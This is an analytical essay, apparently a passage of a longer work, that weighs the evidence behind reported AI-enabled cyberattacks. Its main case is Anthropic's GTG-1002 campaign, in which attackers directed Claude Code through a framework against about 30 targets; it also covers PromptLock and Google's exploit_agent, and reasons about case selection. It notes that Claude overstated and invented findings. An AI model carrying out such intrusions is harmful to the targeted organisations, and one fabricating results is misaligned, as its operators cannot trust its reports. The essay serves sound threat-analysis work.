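ESET correctly described how the PromptLock samples used AI, and the samples remain good evidence that such a program is possible. But they don't support ESET's inference that criminals were building one. Raz's group would have uploaded the prototype whether or not any criminal had the same idea, so the likelihood ratio for that claim is about 1. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* describes Google's later discovery of malware in real operations that relied on AI models. That discovery is separate evidence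 and doesn't make PromptLock a criminal case.

The mistake came to light quickly because the people who knew the answer could recognise the samples. This suggests that a report can rise above its original ceiling if outsiders are able to check it and no correction appears. Suppose f, the chance that a false report would appear, is 0.05, but the publisher has released enough detail that outsiders would have exposed 80% of false claims by now. The chance that a false report would both appear and remain uncorrected is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the ceiling rises from 20 to 100. If nobody outside can check the claim, the absence of a correction adds nothing. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 falls between these cases. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that the company shared technical traces of the attack privately but not with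 the public.

The other claim was that AI was involved in about 80% of roughly 2,800 ransomware incidents. It came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper treated almost every major ransomware group as a user of AI without giving evidence. MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper from its website.

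The 2,800 incidents are not independent evidence of AI use, because one team classified them all. The paper attributed attacks to groups that supposedly used AI, so if the team wrongly labelled a group, every attack by that group became another error. Even a group that does use AI may use it for one attack and not for the next. The paper's 80% figure amounts to 2,240 AI attacks, while Miessler's database has 32 AI attacks of every kind for 2023 and 2024 together. The database must be missing a great many, so this doesn't refute the paper. But almost all of the supposed AI attacks had left no public evidence of AI, so the paper needed to explain how they were identified.

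### When outsiders reach the attacker's files

Occasionally an investigator obtains evidence that attackers made for their own use. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives two examples. The firm Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and obtained the project's files, the standing instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the permissions the attacker had given it. Check Point Research watched the infrastructure on which someone was developing malware called VoidLink. It used internal documents and code found there to reconstruct how and when the developer had used AI.

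ESET had a finished program and had to guess who made it and why. Gambit and Check Point could read the plans and instructions behind the work, so they had much less to guess. Neither firm had to rely on an AI provider's account of events. If the provider later published its own logs of the same activity, two observers with separate access would have documented it.

Until that happens, readers depend on what each firm chose to publish about the files. Suppose the 0.049 in the earlier example consists of a 0.039 chance of honest misreading and a 0.01 chance of exaggeration. If having the attacker's files cuts the chance of misreading to 0.009, f falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and the ceiling rises from 20 to 50. This makes the report stronger evidence for readers, but the files are much stronger evidence for the firm that holds them.

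### What it means to be first

On 16 November 2026 Google reported on an AI system called exploit_agent, which its researchers had found on an exposed server. The system compares widely used software before and after a security update, works out what the update fixed, and attacks computers that have not yet installed it. The server also held data stolen from victims. Because Google had the attacker's own files, its description of what the system was built to do deserves a good deal of trust.

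*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) described an attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion, but it quoted Google making a narrower claim about automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop for the first time". Google's Kelli Vanderlee was more careful in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), calling it "the first example that we identified" of a threat actor automating those steps with language models.

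There had been several firsts already. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first attacker it had identified using a "zero-day" exploit, one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker, that it believed had been developed with AI. Sysdig's first followed in July. The claims are compatible because each has a different definition:

| Case | What was new | What the claim does not cover |
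|---|---|---|
| PromptLock, August 2025 | Ransomware that uses an AI model | Any real attack |
| Google, May 2026 | A zero-day exploit probably developed with AI | AI running the attack |
| Sysdig, July 2026 | AI carrying out a whole extortion operation | AI choosing the victim or finding a new flaw |
| Google, November 2026 | AI finding and exploiting flaws unaided | Flaws that the software's maker had not yet fixed |

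The Hugging Face intrusion also came before Google's November case, and Hugging Face said an AI agent drove it "end-to-end". It doesn't contradict Vanderlee, because the agent belonged to an AI company running a test, not to a threat actor. Two months before the November report, Google had yet to see fully autonomous zero-day exploitation of live targets, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. The November report doesn't contradict that finding, because vendors had already fixed the flaws that exploit_agent worked on, so they were not zero-days.

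Almost any case can be called the first of its kind if enough conditions are attached. Four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a criminal ran the attack and whether the AI found the flaw itself, give 16 possible combinations, and each can have its own first case. A reader learns more from the answers to these questions than from the claim that a case was the first. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the Google case to Information Age without relying on such a claim. He said the attacker had arranged for an AI system to start from a newly released fix and end in "an attempted break-in", with nobody directing the individual steps. According to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked and noted that some AI-written exploits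 failed, so "attempted" is an important qualification.

Even with an agreed definition, the first case that anyone notices is probably not the first to happen. If investigators have a 1 in 20 chance of noticing each attack of some kind, including the first, they will miss 19 on average before they notice one. Vanderlee's wording covers only what Google itself had identified, so there could have been earlier attacks.

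## What does the 2025 espionage campaign show when each claim is tested separately?

A year before Google's announcement, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation by a group the company labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack that an AI had carried out mostly by itself. Within days, security researchers were arguing over how much of the report to believe.

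The report on the 2025 espionage campaign makes five separate claims: that the campaign happened, that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran it, that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, that AI helped the attackers more than ordinary hacking tools would have, and that nobody had documented such an attack before. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

### What Anthropic reported

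Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out how far the campaign reached, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. The attackers had used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at no more than four and reported that the US government was not breached.

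People chose the targets and built a program, which Anthropic calls a framework, that assigned tasks to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude searched for weaknesses, exploited them, collected logins and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People decided when to move from searching to attacking, whether to use the stolen logins and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical (hands-on) work of the attacks.

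Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have logins that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. It said that most of the hacking tools were standard open-source ones and that most of the attempted break-ins failed. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave much the same account under oath at a December 2025 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

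### Five claims and their rivals

The table compares each claim with its strongest alternative. The likelihood ratios are rough judgements for a reader who has the public evidence but can't see Anthropic's logs.

| Claim | Best rival explanation | Main evidence | Type of test | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign happened | Anthropic misread harmless activity or made the story up | A detailed report that many outsiders were in a position to contradict | Smoking gun | 50 to 200 |
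| A Chinese state-sponsored group ran it | Hackers in China ran it without state backing | Network infrastructure, choice of targets, working hours | Mostly hoop tests | 3 to 10 |
| AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | The figure leaves out much of the human work | Speed and number of requests to Claude | Hoop test | 1.5 to 3 |
| AI gave more than ordinary tools would have | The same people would have done as well without it | Anthropic's estimate that Claude replaced a team of ten | Straw in the wind | 2 to 4 for labour saved, about 1 for targets breached |
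| It was the first documented case | Somebody had already documented one | No critic has pointed to a clear earlier case | Hoop test | 5 to 10 |

### Did the campaign happen?

The most common complaint was about missing evidence. Security firms usually publish "indicators of compromise" with such reports, which are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, who had also challenged the claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware, wrote that on actionable intelligence, "there's nothing in the report". He suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators because "they don't want to be called out", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

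Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to make them public. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers.

This reply makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the campaign, though it doesn't help a company that wants to check its own systems. Anthropic's competitors would have had the data and a commercial reason to expose a false story, and the organisations that Anthropic notified could have contradicted it. If Claude had really been working for security testers hired by the targets, for instance, at least one target would probably have said so.

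The ratio of between 50 and 200 assumes, for illustration, that Anthropic had a 2 to 4% chance of publishing such a report if no campaign had taken place, and that the mistake or lie had a 25 to 50% chance of staying hidden for a year. Multiplying these gives a 0.5 to 2% chance of a false report that nobody has exposed.

Public indicators would have raised that ratio further. But they would have done little to settle the more disputed question of how much the AI did, because an internet address looks the same whether a person or an AI is using it.

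### Who ran it?

Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the company didn't at first explain how it had identified the group. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, complained of "accusations made without evidence". Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that no independent agency had confirmed the attribution.

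Klein and Graham later gave some of the reasons. The group's network infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets were the kind that China's Ministry of State Security would want. Its members worked from about nine to six with a lunch break, and took off weekends and at least one Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had further evidence it could not disclose.

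The working hours are good evidence that the attackers were not a group in Europe or America, unless they were deliberately imitating a Chinese one. They are much weaker evidence against a private company in China, whose staff would keep the same hours. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives a reason to take that kind of alternative explanation seriously. It describes another group of Chinese-speaking hackers, GTG-10007, who probed foreign governments' networks and included two people Anthropic identified as undergraduates.

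The attackers' methods don't help much to identify them, because anyone can download the same tools. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a paper on identifying hackers by their techniques, suggests this problem may get worse if many groups use similar AI agents to carry out their attacks.

Some critics thought the choice of Claude was evidence against a Chinese state group. The security researcher known as the Grugq, quoted in The Stack, asked why China's hackers needed an American company's model if their own country was so strong in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also found it odd that state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Graham's explanation was that American models were the best available. Microsoft and OpenAI had already reported state hackers using AI tools, and Anthropic later caught another group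 using Claude and linked that group to Russian intelligence-gathering. So the choice of Claude counts only slightly against a state group.

Rough likelihood ratios for state backing might be 1 to 1.5 for the working hours, 2 to 3 for the targets, 2 to 3 for the infrastructure as Anthropic describes it, and 0.75 for the choice of Claude. Their product is about 3 to 10, which would take a reader from even odds to between 75 and 91% confidence. Someone who has examined the infrastructure could give it a far higher ratio.

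### How much of the work did the AI do?

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could have got such good work out of Claude. He asked in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when "the rest of us have to deal with ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips".

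This argument for a low prior probability is understandable given how hard these tools could be to use in 2025, but it treats Anthropic's figure as a success rate. Anthropic estimated how much of the work Claude did, up to 90%, and not how well Claude did it. An AI can do nearly all the work on 30 break-ins and still fail at 26 of them. There was also some independent evidence that AI could do this kind of work. Earlier in 2025, an AI tool from the start-up XBOW had topped the rankings at companies that pay people to find security flaws.

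Anthropic's main evidence for the 80 to 90% figure was the pace of the requests to Claude. There were thousands at the peak, often several per second, and the company wrote that this tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". Anthropic treated the pace as doubly decisive evidence, but it is only a hoop test. It rules out a person typing each request. It also leaves no doubt that the attackers used AI, unlike the speed of the Mittwald intruder, because these were requests to an AI model. But a framework whose human developers had made most of the decisions in advance could have produced the same pace by feeding Claude small tasks in a fixed order.

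Anthropic's web summary originally gave the speed as "thousands of requests per second", and the company corrected this the next day. The mistake greatly exaggerated the speed but makes almost no difference to the argument, since no person can type several requests per second and a program can send thousands.

A bigger problem is that "80 to 90% of the work" has no agreed meaning. In the example above, the operator's share of the working time was between 1 and 14%. But according to the same summary, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign, and by that measure they made all the decisions that mattered most. Neither measure includes building the framework, which Klein called "the hardest part of this entire system".

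Claude's share of the work depends on whether the time spent building the framework is counted. To use invented figures, suppose Claude spent 5 hours on each of the 30 targets and the operator spent 15 minutes on each. Claude's share of those 157.5 hours is 95%, but it falls to 49% if the total also includes 150 hours that people spent building the framework.

If Anthropic's 80 to 90% figure is misleading because it leaves out work like this, an honest analyst working from Claude's logs could still easily have reached it. The chance of that seems to be between one-third and two-thirds, so the analyst would be only 1.5 to 3 times as likely to report the figure if it were accurate as if it were misleading. The weaker claim that Claude carried out a large part of the attacks is much safer. Klein described the campaign to CyberScoop as "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

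### Did it give the attackers more than ordinary tools?

Beaumont called the techniques "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Other researchers compared Claude to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that attackers and security testers have used for decades. Jen Easterly, a former head of America's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI".

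Anthropic estimated how much human labour Claude replaced. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude, and Graham told Congress that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. Graham called the estimate preliminary. Neither explained how Anthropic arrived at it, and there is no earlier campaign by the same group to compare it with.

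If Graham's estimate is right, a low success rate is compatible with a large uplift. One operator with up to four successful break-ins would have done very well, since a team of ten would have needed 40 to match four per person, and there were only about 30 targets. Older methods might still have worked better, a possibility Ars Technica raised when it asked what use the automation was if so few of the attacks succeeded.

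The attackers built a framework around Claude and used it on about 30 targets, which is more likely if it saved them labour than if it didn't. They might also have been experimenting, so this supports only a modest likelihood ratio, between 2 and 4, for the claim that Claude saved them labour. The ratio is about 1 for the claim that Claude got them into places they could not otherwise have reached, because their tools were ordinary and nobody outside Anthropic and the victims knows how hard the breached systems were to enter.

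Anthropic also concluded that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now "potentially perform large-scale attacks of this nature". GTG-1002 provides almost no evidence of this because, by Anthropic's description, it was well resourced and professional, and it had the skill to build the framework and notice when Claude was making things up.

### Was it new?

Anthropic and its critics agree that the techniques were not new. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here", Beaumont told Ars Technica, and Graham testified that the campaign had produced no fundamentally novel techniques. Anthropic claimed that this was the first documented attack on this scale in which an AI did so much of the work.

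In the closest earlier case, the security firm Volexity found China-backed hackers using language models that summer to choose targets, write phishing emails and create malware. Volexity published indicators, as The Stack pointed out when criticising Anthropic for not doing so. But unlike Anthropic, Volexity had to infer the use of AI from clues such as the hackers' nonsensical decisions, and it warned that no single clue was conclusive. It also described AI helping with parts of a campaign rather than running most of one.

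Anthropic's many critics had strong reason to look for an earlier example. If one had been documented, there is perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that none of them would have produced it by now, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5 to 10 for the claim that this was the first documented case. For the claim that this was the first such attack to take place, the ratio is close to 1.

### Critics of different claims

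Much of the dispute is between people whose claims are compatible. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at America's National Security Agency, concluded bluntly that the attack worked. Joyce (2026), in *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage*, attributes the advantage to scale and patience, since a machine can keep reading code without getting tired. Beaumont thought the report's operational impact on defenders "should likely be zero" because existing defences would probably catch the tools. Both could be right, because an attack can work on a few targets even if a well-run security team would detect everything it uses.

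The critics also disagreed with each other. Tentler found Anthropic's account hard to believe, while Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, found it unsurprising. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), Murray explained that many of the tasks in a break-in resemble the programming tasks that Claude Code is designed for. He shared Tentler's doubts about reliability and regretted that defenders could not check whether they had been victims. But he thought it would be foolish to assume that AI hacking would stay as limited as it was, and called the report "a timely reminder" to invest in security. These judgments do not depend on whether the AI's share was 60% or 90%.

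Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, criticized Anthropic's motives. When US senator Chris Murphy reacted to the report with alarm, LeCun replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture" and accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Meta released open models, so it also had an interest in the argument.

Anthropic did use the case to argue for policies. Graham asked Congress for government testing of models, better sharing of threat information, and continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, observed that the story made Claude look more capable than its Chinese competitors and made Anthropic look responsible, but also cited research suggesting that scandals put customers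 off.

A motive to exaggerate is most likely to produce false claims where exaggerating is easy and nobody can check. Anthropic would have taken a great risk by inventing 30 targets, but little risk by choosing the most impressive way to measure Claude's share of the work. LeCun's objection is therefore a good reason to discount the 80 to 90% figure and the ten-person team claim, but not to doubt that the campaign took place.

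### What Anthropic's later statements add

Anthropic has returned to the case several times. Graham testified under oath, which should make deliberate exaggeration less likely but doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because Graham was relying on the same investigation.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) gave each of 832 banned accounts or groups a risk score, and GTG-1002 received the maximum of 100. The score adds together judgements about the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Anthropic's staff made those judgements from Anthropic's records, and one of the three authors, Klein, had defended the original report. GTG-1002 would probably have scored just as high if that report had overstated Claude's role. If, for example, the chance of a top score was 95% if the report was right and 80% if it was exaggerated, the likelihood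 ratio would be about 1.2, and the score would raise a reader's confidence in the report from 50% to 54%.

In the same study, GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk attackers used a similar range and several low-risk ones used more than 30. This separate measure could have shown the group to be exceptional but didn't, which supports Beaumont's view of the techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the high score to the group's use of an AI agent to link the techniques into a whole operation, but outsiders have the least evidence for that part of the account.

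In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's way of working had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". These were different attackers using different accounts, so the finding adds to the evidence from the 2025 campaign. One of them, a lone French-speaking activist, got into at least 14 of 42 targets. That case is evidence for the claim about less experienced groups, which was only a prediction in November 2025.

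If many attackers were running AI agents in 2026, it is more plausible that GTG-1002 did so in 2025. This is weaker evidence about GTG-1002 itself, though, because the later attackers may have had better models and Anthropic may have overestimated autonomy in every case. Anthropic also cautioned that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, which bears on the earlier argument over percentages.

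The September report attributes the 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. Although this sounds less certain than "high confidence", the difference probably means little because Anthropic uses the same phrase for state-linked hackers throughout the report. Counting each repetition of the original attribution as new support would also be a mistake.

Other people's retellings add even less. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that GTG-1002 "settled a question that had been theoretical until then", but its source for the campaign is Anthropic. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues hacking techniques, has an entry for the campaign and attributes it to a "likely China nexus" group. Some details have changed in the retelling. Lee's account of the congressional hearing, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, refers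 to about 30 US targets, whereas Graham's written testimony described them as systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies". The House Committee on Homeland Security, which called the hearing, had been more careful about the AI's role than many headlines were. The full title of its *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

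Others, including Google and the Swiss government, have since reported attacks by AI agents, so readers no longer have to trust Anthropic to believe that such attacks are possible. But those cases came a year later and involved different systems, so they can't show how much Claude did in September 2025. The best evidence on that would be a breached organisation's own record of the intrusion. If one were published, outsiders could compare the timing of the attackers' steps with Anthropic's account of when Claude was working and when it was waiting for human approval.

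## Can one well-chosen case count for more than many ordinary ones?

Campaigns by a skilled group such as GTG-1002 can't show whether AI lets unskilled people run whole attacks. A single attack by someone who plainly lacked the skill might be better evidence than a dozen more of those campaigns. Social scientists call a case this informative a crucial case, and they have argued for decades about whether such cases exist.

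### Hard cases and easy cases

The political scientist Harry Eckstein introduced the idea in 1975. Gerring explains in *Techniques for Choosing Cases* that Eckstein meant a case so central to a theory that nobody should trust the theory unless it closely fits the case. Few real cases are that decisive, so researchers usually settle for most-likely or least-likely cases, which are weaker tests. In a most-likely case, a theory should hold if it holds anywhere, so a failure there damages the theory. In a least-likely case, the theory should hold only if it holds very widely, so a success there is impressive evidence for it.

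Gerring's example of a least-likely case is Li Settlement, a village in south-eastern China. The political scientist Lily Tsai had a theory that strong religious or family ties lead to better village government. Li Settlement had such ties but was poor, and little else about it suggested it would be well governed. Yet it had paved roads with drainage ditches, which were rare in rural China and are hard to explain without the ties.

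Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, calls this reasoning the "Sinatra inference", after the lyric about New York, "if I can make it there I can make it anywhere". If social ties can get roads built in Li Settlement, they should also get them built in richer villages. A theory's success in a least-likely case, or its failure in a most-likely case, should change beliefs a lot, while the opposite results should change beliefs only a little because everybody expected them.

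The same asymmetry appears in likelihood ratios. One claim is that AI lets unskilled people run whole attacks, and a rival claim is that AI mostly helps people who are already skilled. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Chance if the claim is right | Chance if the rival is right | Likelihood ratio | Decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled state group succeeds with AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | +0.5 |
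| A skilled state group fails with AI | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| A demonstrably unskilled person succeeds with AI | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | +10 |
| A demonstrably unskilled person fails with AI | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.7 | −1.4 |

With these figures, about twenty successes by separate skilled groups would count for as much as one success by an unskilled person. So one case can count for more than many ordinary ones, if the 0.03 is right.

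### Surprising to whom?

The unskilled person's success supports the claim only if it was less likely under the rival. Its low probability under the claim, 0.3, does not by itself make it strong evidence. If its probability under the rival had also been 0.3, the ratio would be 1 and the case would not help decide between the two. If that probability had been 0.4, the success would count slightly against the claim.

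McKeown (2016), in *Article Review 56*, makes this easy to see by writing Bayes' rule as follows:

posterior = prior × (chance of the outcome if the theory is true / overall chance of the outcome)

For a reader who starts at 50%, the overall chance of the unskilled person succeeding is (0.3 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.165, and the posterior is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.165, or 91%. The 0.3 is in the numerator, so lowering it can only reduce the posterior. If a theory gave the outcome no chance, the outcome would refute it, however hard the case looked.

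Part of the confusion comes from differing definitions of a least-likely case. McKeown defines it as a case where the theory gives the outcome its lowest probability. Gerring defines it as one where everything except the factor being studied points towards failure. Only Gerring's definition ensures that a success is hard to explain in other ways. Levy adds that a least-likely case is most useful when the leading rival theory strongly predicts the opposite result.

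Gerring borrows an example from the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach. Suppose a fortune-teller says that a dark stranger will cross your path one day. When it happens, you will probably think the fortune-teller was guessing. But if the fortune-teller had also told you exactly how many hairs the stranger had, you would have to reconsider, because no guess would have got that right.

A case of AI misuse can be hard in one respect and easy in another. For example, if a teenager with no training used a chatbot to break into a school's server, the teenager's lack of skill would make this look like a least-likely case. But if the school had left its server almost unprotected, the teenager might have got in with a free program and an online video. Under the rival claim, the break-in might then have a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.03, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 1.2. The Sinatra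 inference would also fail, since getting into that school's server doesn't mean the teenager could get into a bank's.

### Doubts about crucial cases

Gerring thinks the power of a crucial case depends mostly on the theory being tested. The standard example of a successful test is the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein had predicted how far the sun's gravity would shift the apparent positions of stars that appeared close to it, and no other theory made the same prediction. Light also bends the same way everywhere, so one eclipse could stand for all of them. Human behavior is seldom that consistent, and few theories predict it that precisely.

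Gerring thinks a single case is better at refuting a theory than confirming one, provided the theory allows no exceptions. One theory held that a country could be politically stable only if it was fairly homogeneous or its social divisions cut across one another. The Netherlands was peaceful although its divisions reinforced one another, and scholars commonly treat Arend Lijphart's study of it as a refutation. But a defender could still reply that the theory is usually right. Gerring expects that people who are struck by how irregular human behaviour is will accept crucial cases only for "disconfirming absurdly rigid causal laws".

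Some claims about AI misuse allow no exceptions, such as "Nobody without hacking skills can run a whole attack, even with AI". One well-documented counterexample would refute this claim, but would not show how many unskilled people could do the same, or against which targets.

It is also difficult to establish that a case was hard. *Hard Thinking about Hard and Easy Cases in Security Studies* (Rapport, 2015) found at least 36 articles since 1997 in one journal that used most-likely or least-likely cases to defend or attack a theory. Some scholars justified the label by pointing to conditions in the case that worked against the outcome, and others argued from prior probabilities. The labels often looked plausible until someone examined them. In the 1990s, for example, scholars who explained politics by norms and identity turned to military security, supposedly the hardest subject for such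 theories, but critics replied that they had picked easy cases.

Rapport set out steps for working out how hard a case is, but conceded that such claims "can normally be challenged on reasonable grounds". McKeown's review is more pessimistic because most theories in the field are stated only in words, so at best they rank outcomes as more or less likely. When several factors have opposing effects and nobody knows their weights, the theory makes no definite prediction. One example is an unskilled attacker using an excellent model against a moderately well-defended target.

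McKeown also worries that a few cases won't bring people with different priors into agreement. In ordinary statistics, their views gradually converge as data accumulate, but when there are only a few cases, as with wars between great powers, their conclusions continue to depend on their priors. McKeown accepts that a surprising case can justify a large change of mind, but thinks case studies are more useful for finding out how an outcome came about than for testing theories.

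Beach and Pedersen (2018), in *Selecting appropriate cases when tracing causal mechanisms*, go further and argue that hard and easy cases are the wrong ones to choose for that purpose. They treat a mechanism as a system of parts that connects a cause to an outcome, so they recommend studying it in a typical case, where the cause, the outcome and the necessary conditions are all present. The political scientist Ingo Rohlfing remarked that the value of most-likely and least-likely cases had been one of the few things in qualitative research that nobody seemed to dispute. That overstates the agreement, since Gerring had called the crucial case "certainly the most controversial" way of choosing one.

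Beach and Pedersen's advice suits someone who wants to know how an AI-run attack works. GTG-1002 would be a good case for that purpose, because the skilled people, the framework and the break-ins were all present. But a defender who wants to know whether the skilled people were necessary has to look at an attack without them.

### Choosing by expected information

Fairfield and Charman would drop the labels and choose the case with the highest expected information gain. To find it, a researcher lists what an investigation might find, works out how much each finding would change the odds, and weights each change by the probability of that finding. In a simple version, the researcher estimates how many decibels, as used in the table above, the result would on average move a reader towards whichever claim is true.

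Suppose researchers can watch one attempt by an unskilled person. If the claim is right, the attempt has a 30% chance of giving 10 decibels of evidence for it and a 70% chance of giving 1.4 decibels against it, which averages 2.0 decibels in its favour. If the rival is right, the average is 1.1 decibels in the rival's favour. A reader who thinks the two equally likely can therefore expect about 1.5 decibels of evidence for whichever is right. The same calculation for an attempt by a skilled group gives about 0.18 decibels.

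So the unskilled attempt is between eight and nine times as informative. This is less than the factor of twenty for a success, because most unskilled attempts will probably fail under either claim, and a failure is only weak evidence.

This method also accounts for the likely quality of the evidence, which a label such as "least-likely" does not. If there were only a 10% chance of establishing that the attacker was unskilled, and the attempt was useless as evidence otherwise, its expected gain would fall to about 0.15 decibels. An investigator with time for one case would then expect to learn slightly more by studying the skilled group.

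Humphreys and Jacobs share the aim of learning as much as possible, but in *Case Selection* they start from an explicit causal model, a set of assumptions about what affects what and how strongly. Their example is abstract. It fits AI misuse quite well if one supplies the labels:

| Attacker | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unskilled | 0 | 0.9 |

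It is odd that AI makes the skilled attackers worse, but this doesn't affect the point. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled, and an investigator can find out whether the attacker in one case was skilled. If the attack was made without AI, the investigator doesn't need to check, because without AI skilled attackers always succeed and unskilled attackers always fail.

An attack that succeeded with AI is worth investigating. The attacker was unskilled with 64% probability, and finding out would settle whether the AI made the difference, because only an unskilled attacker would have needed it to succeed. An attack that failed with AI is less worth investigating, because the probability that the attacker was unskilled is only 17%, which leaves less doubt to resolve.

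Humphreys and Jacobs advise researchers to "beware of simple rules for case selection", and a rule of always studying successful AI attacks fails when they change the model. In the new version, again relabeled here for AI attacks, the unknown factor is whether the target is suitable, meaning that it runs software AI is good at attacking. Attackers without AI succeed half the time against any target, while attackers with AI always succeed against suitable targets and never against others. A successful AI attack therefore already shows that the target was suitable, and investigating the target would add nothing. The case to study is a failed attack without AI, because finding that the target was suitable would show that the attack would have succeeded with AI.

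Nobody has measured these probabilities for real attackers, so investigators can't yet use a causal model to identify the best incident to study. But building one requires them to state what would have happened without AI, the part that incident reports most often leave vague.

### The seller and the extortionist

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes two cases that people might cite for the claim about unskilled attackers. In one, a person in Britain used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic described the seller's "seemingly complete dependency on AI" and judged that they could not have written the difficult parts alone.

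This looks like a least-likely case, and it is good evidence that someone with limited skill can produce a saleable product. It is much weaker evidence that such a person can carry out a whole attack. The report names no victims, and selling ransomware doesn't require breaking into anything. A customer would still have to get the ransomware onto a victim's machines and then collect the money.

It is also unclear how skilled the seller was. The table's ratio of 10 was for a *demonstrably* unskilled person, and Anthropic's evidence was mostly the seller's use of Claude. Someone who asks a chatbot to write all the code may be unable to write it, or may just prefer not to. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write malware.

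Even a small chance of hidden skill makes a success much weaker evidence for the claim. Suppose the seller had gone on to run a successful attack, and that 10% of people who look this unskilled are in fact skilled. Using the table's figures, the chance of success would be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36 if the claim is right, and 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.107 if the rival is right. The ratio falls from 10 to 3.4 because, under the rival claim, somebody who looks unskilled and succeeds is most likely skilled. If 25% are skilled, the ratio falls to 2.

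In the other case, which involved real attacks, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break into networks, decided which data to take and worked out how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

But Anthropic doesn't say that this person was unskilled. The criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods with detailed instructions for attacks, which suggests some experience, although a beginner could have copied them. So for the claim about skill, this case's ratio should be much closer to the skilled group's 1.1 than to 10. The case is better evidence for another of Anthropic's claims, that one person with AI can have the impact of a whole criminal team.

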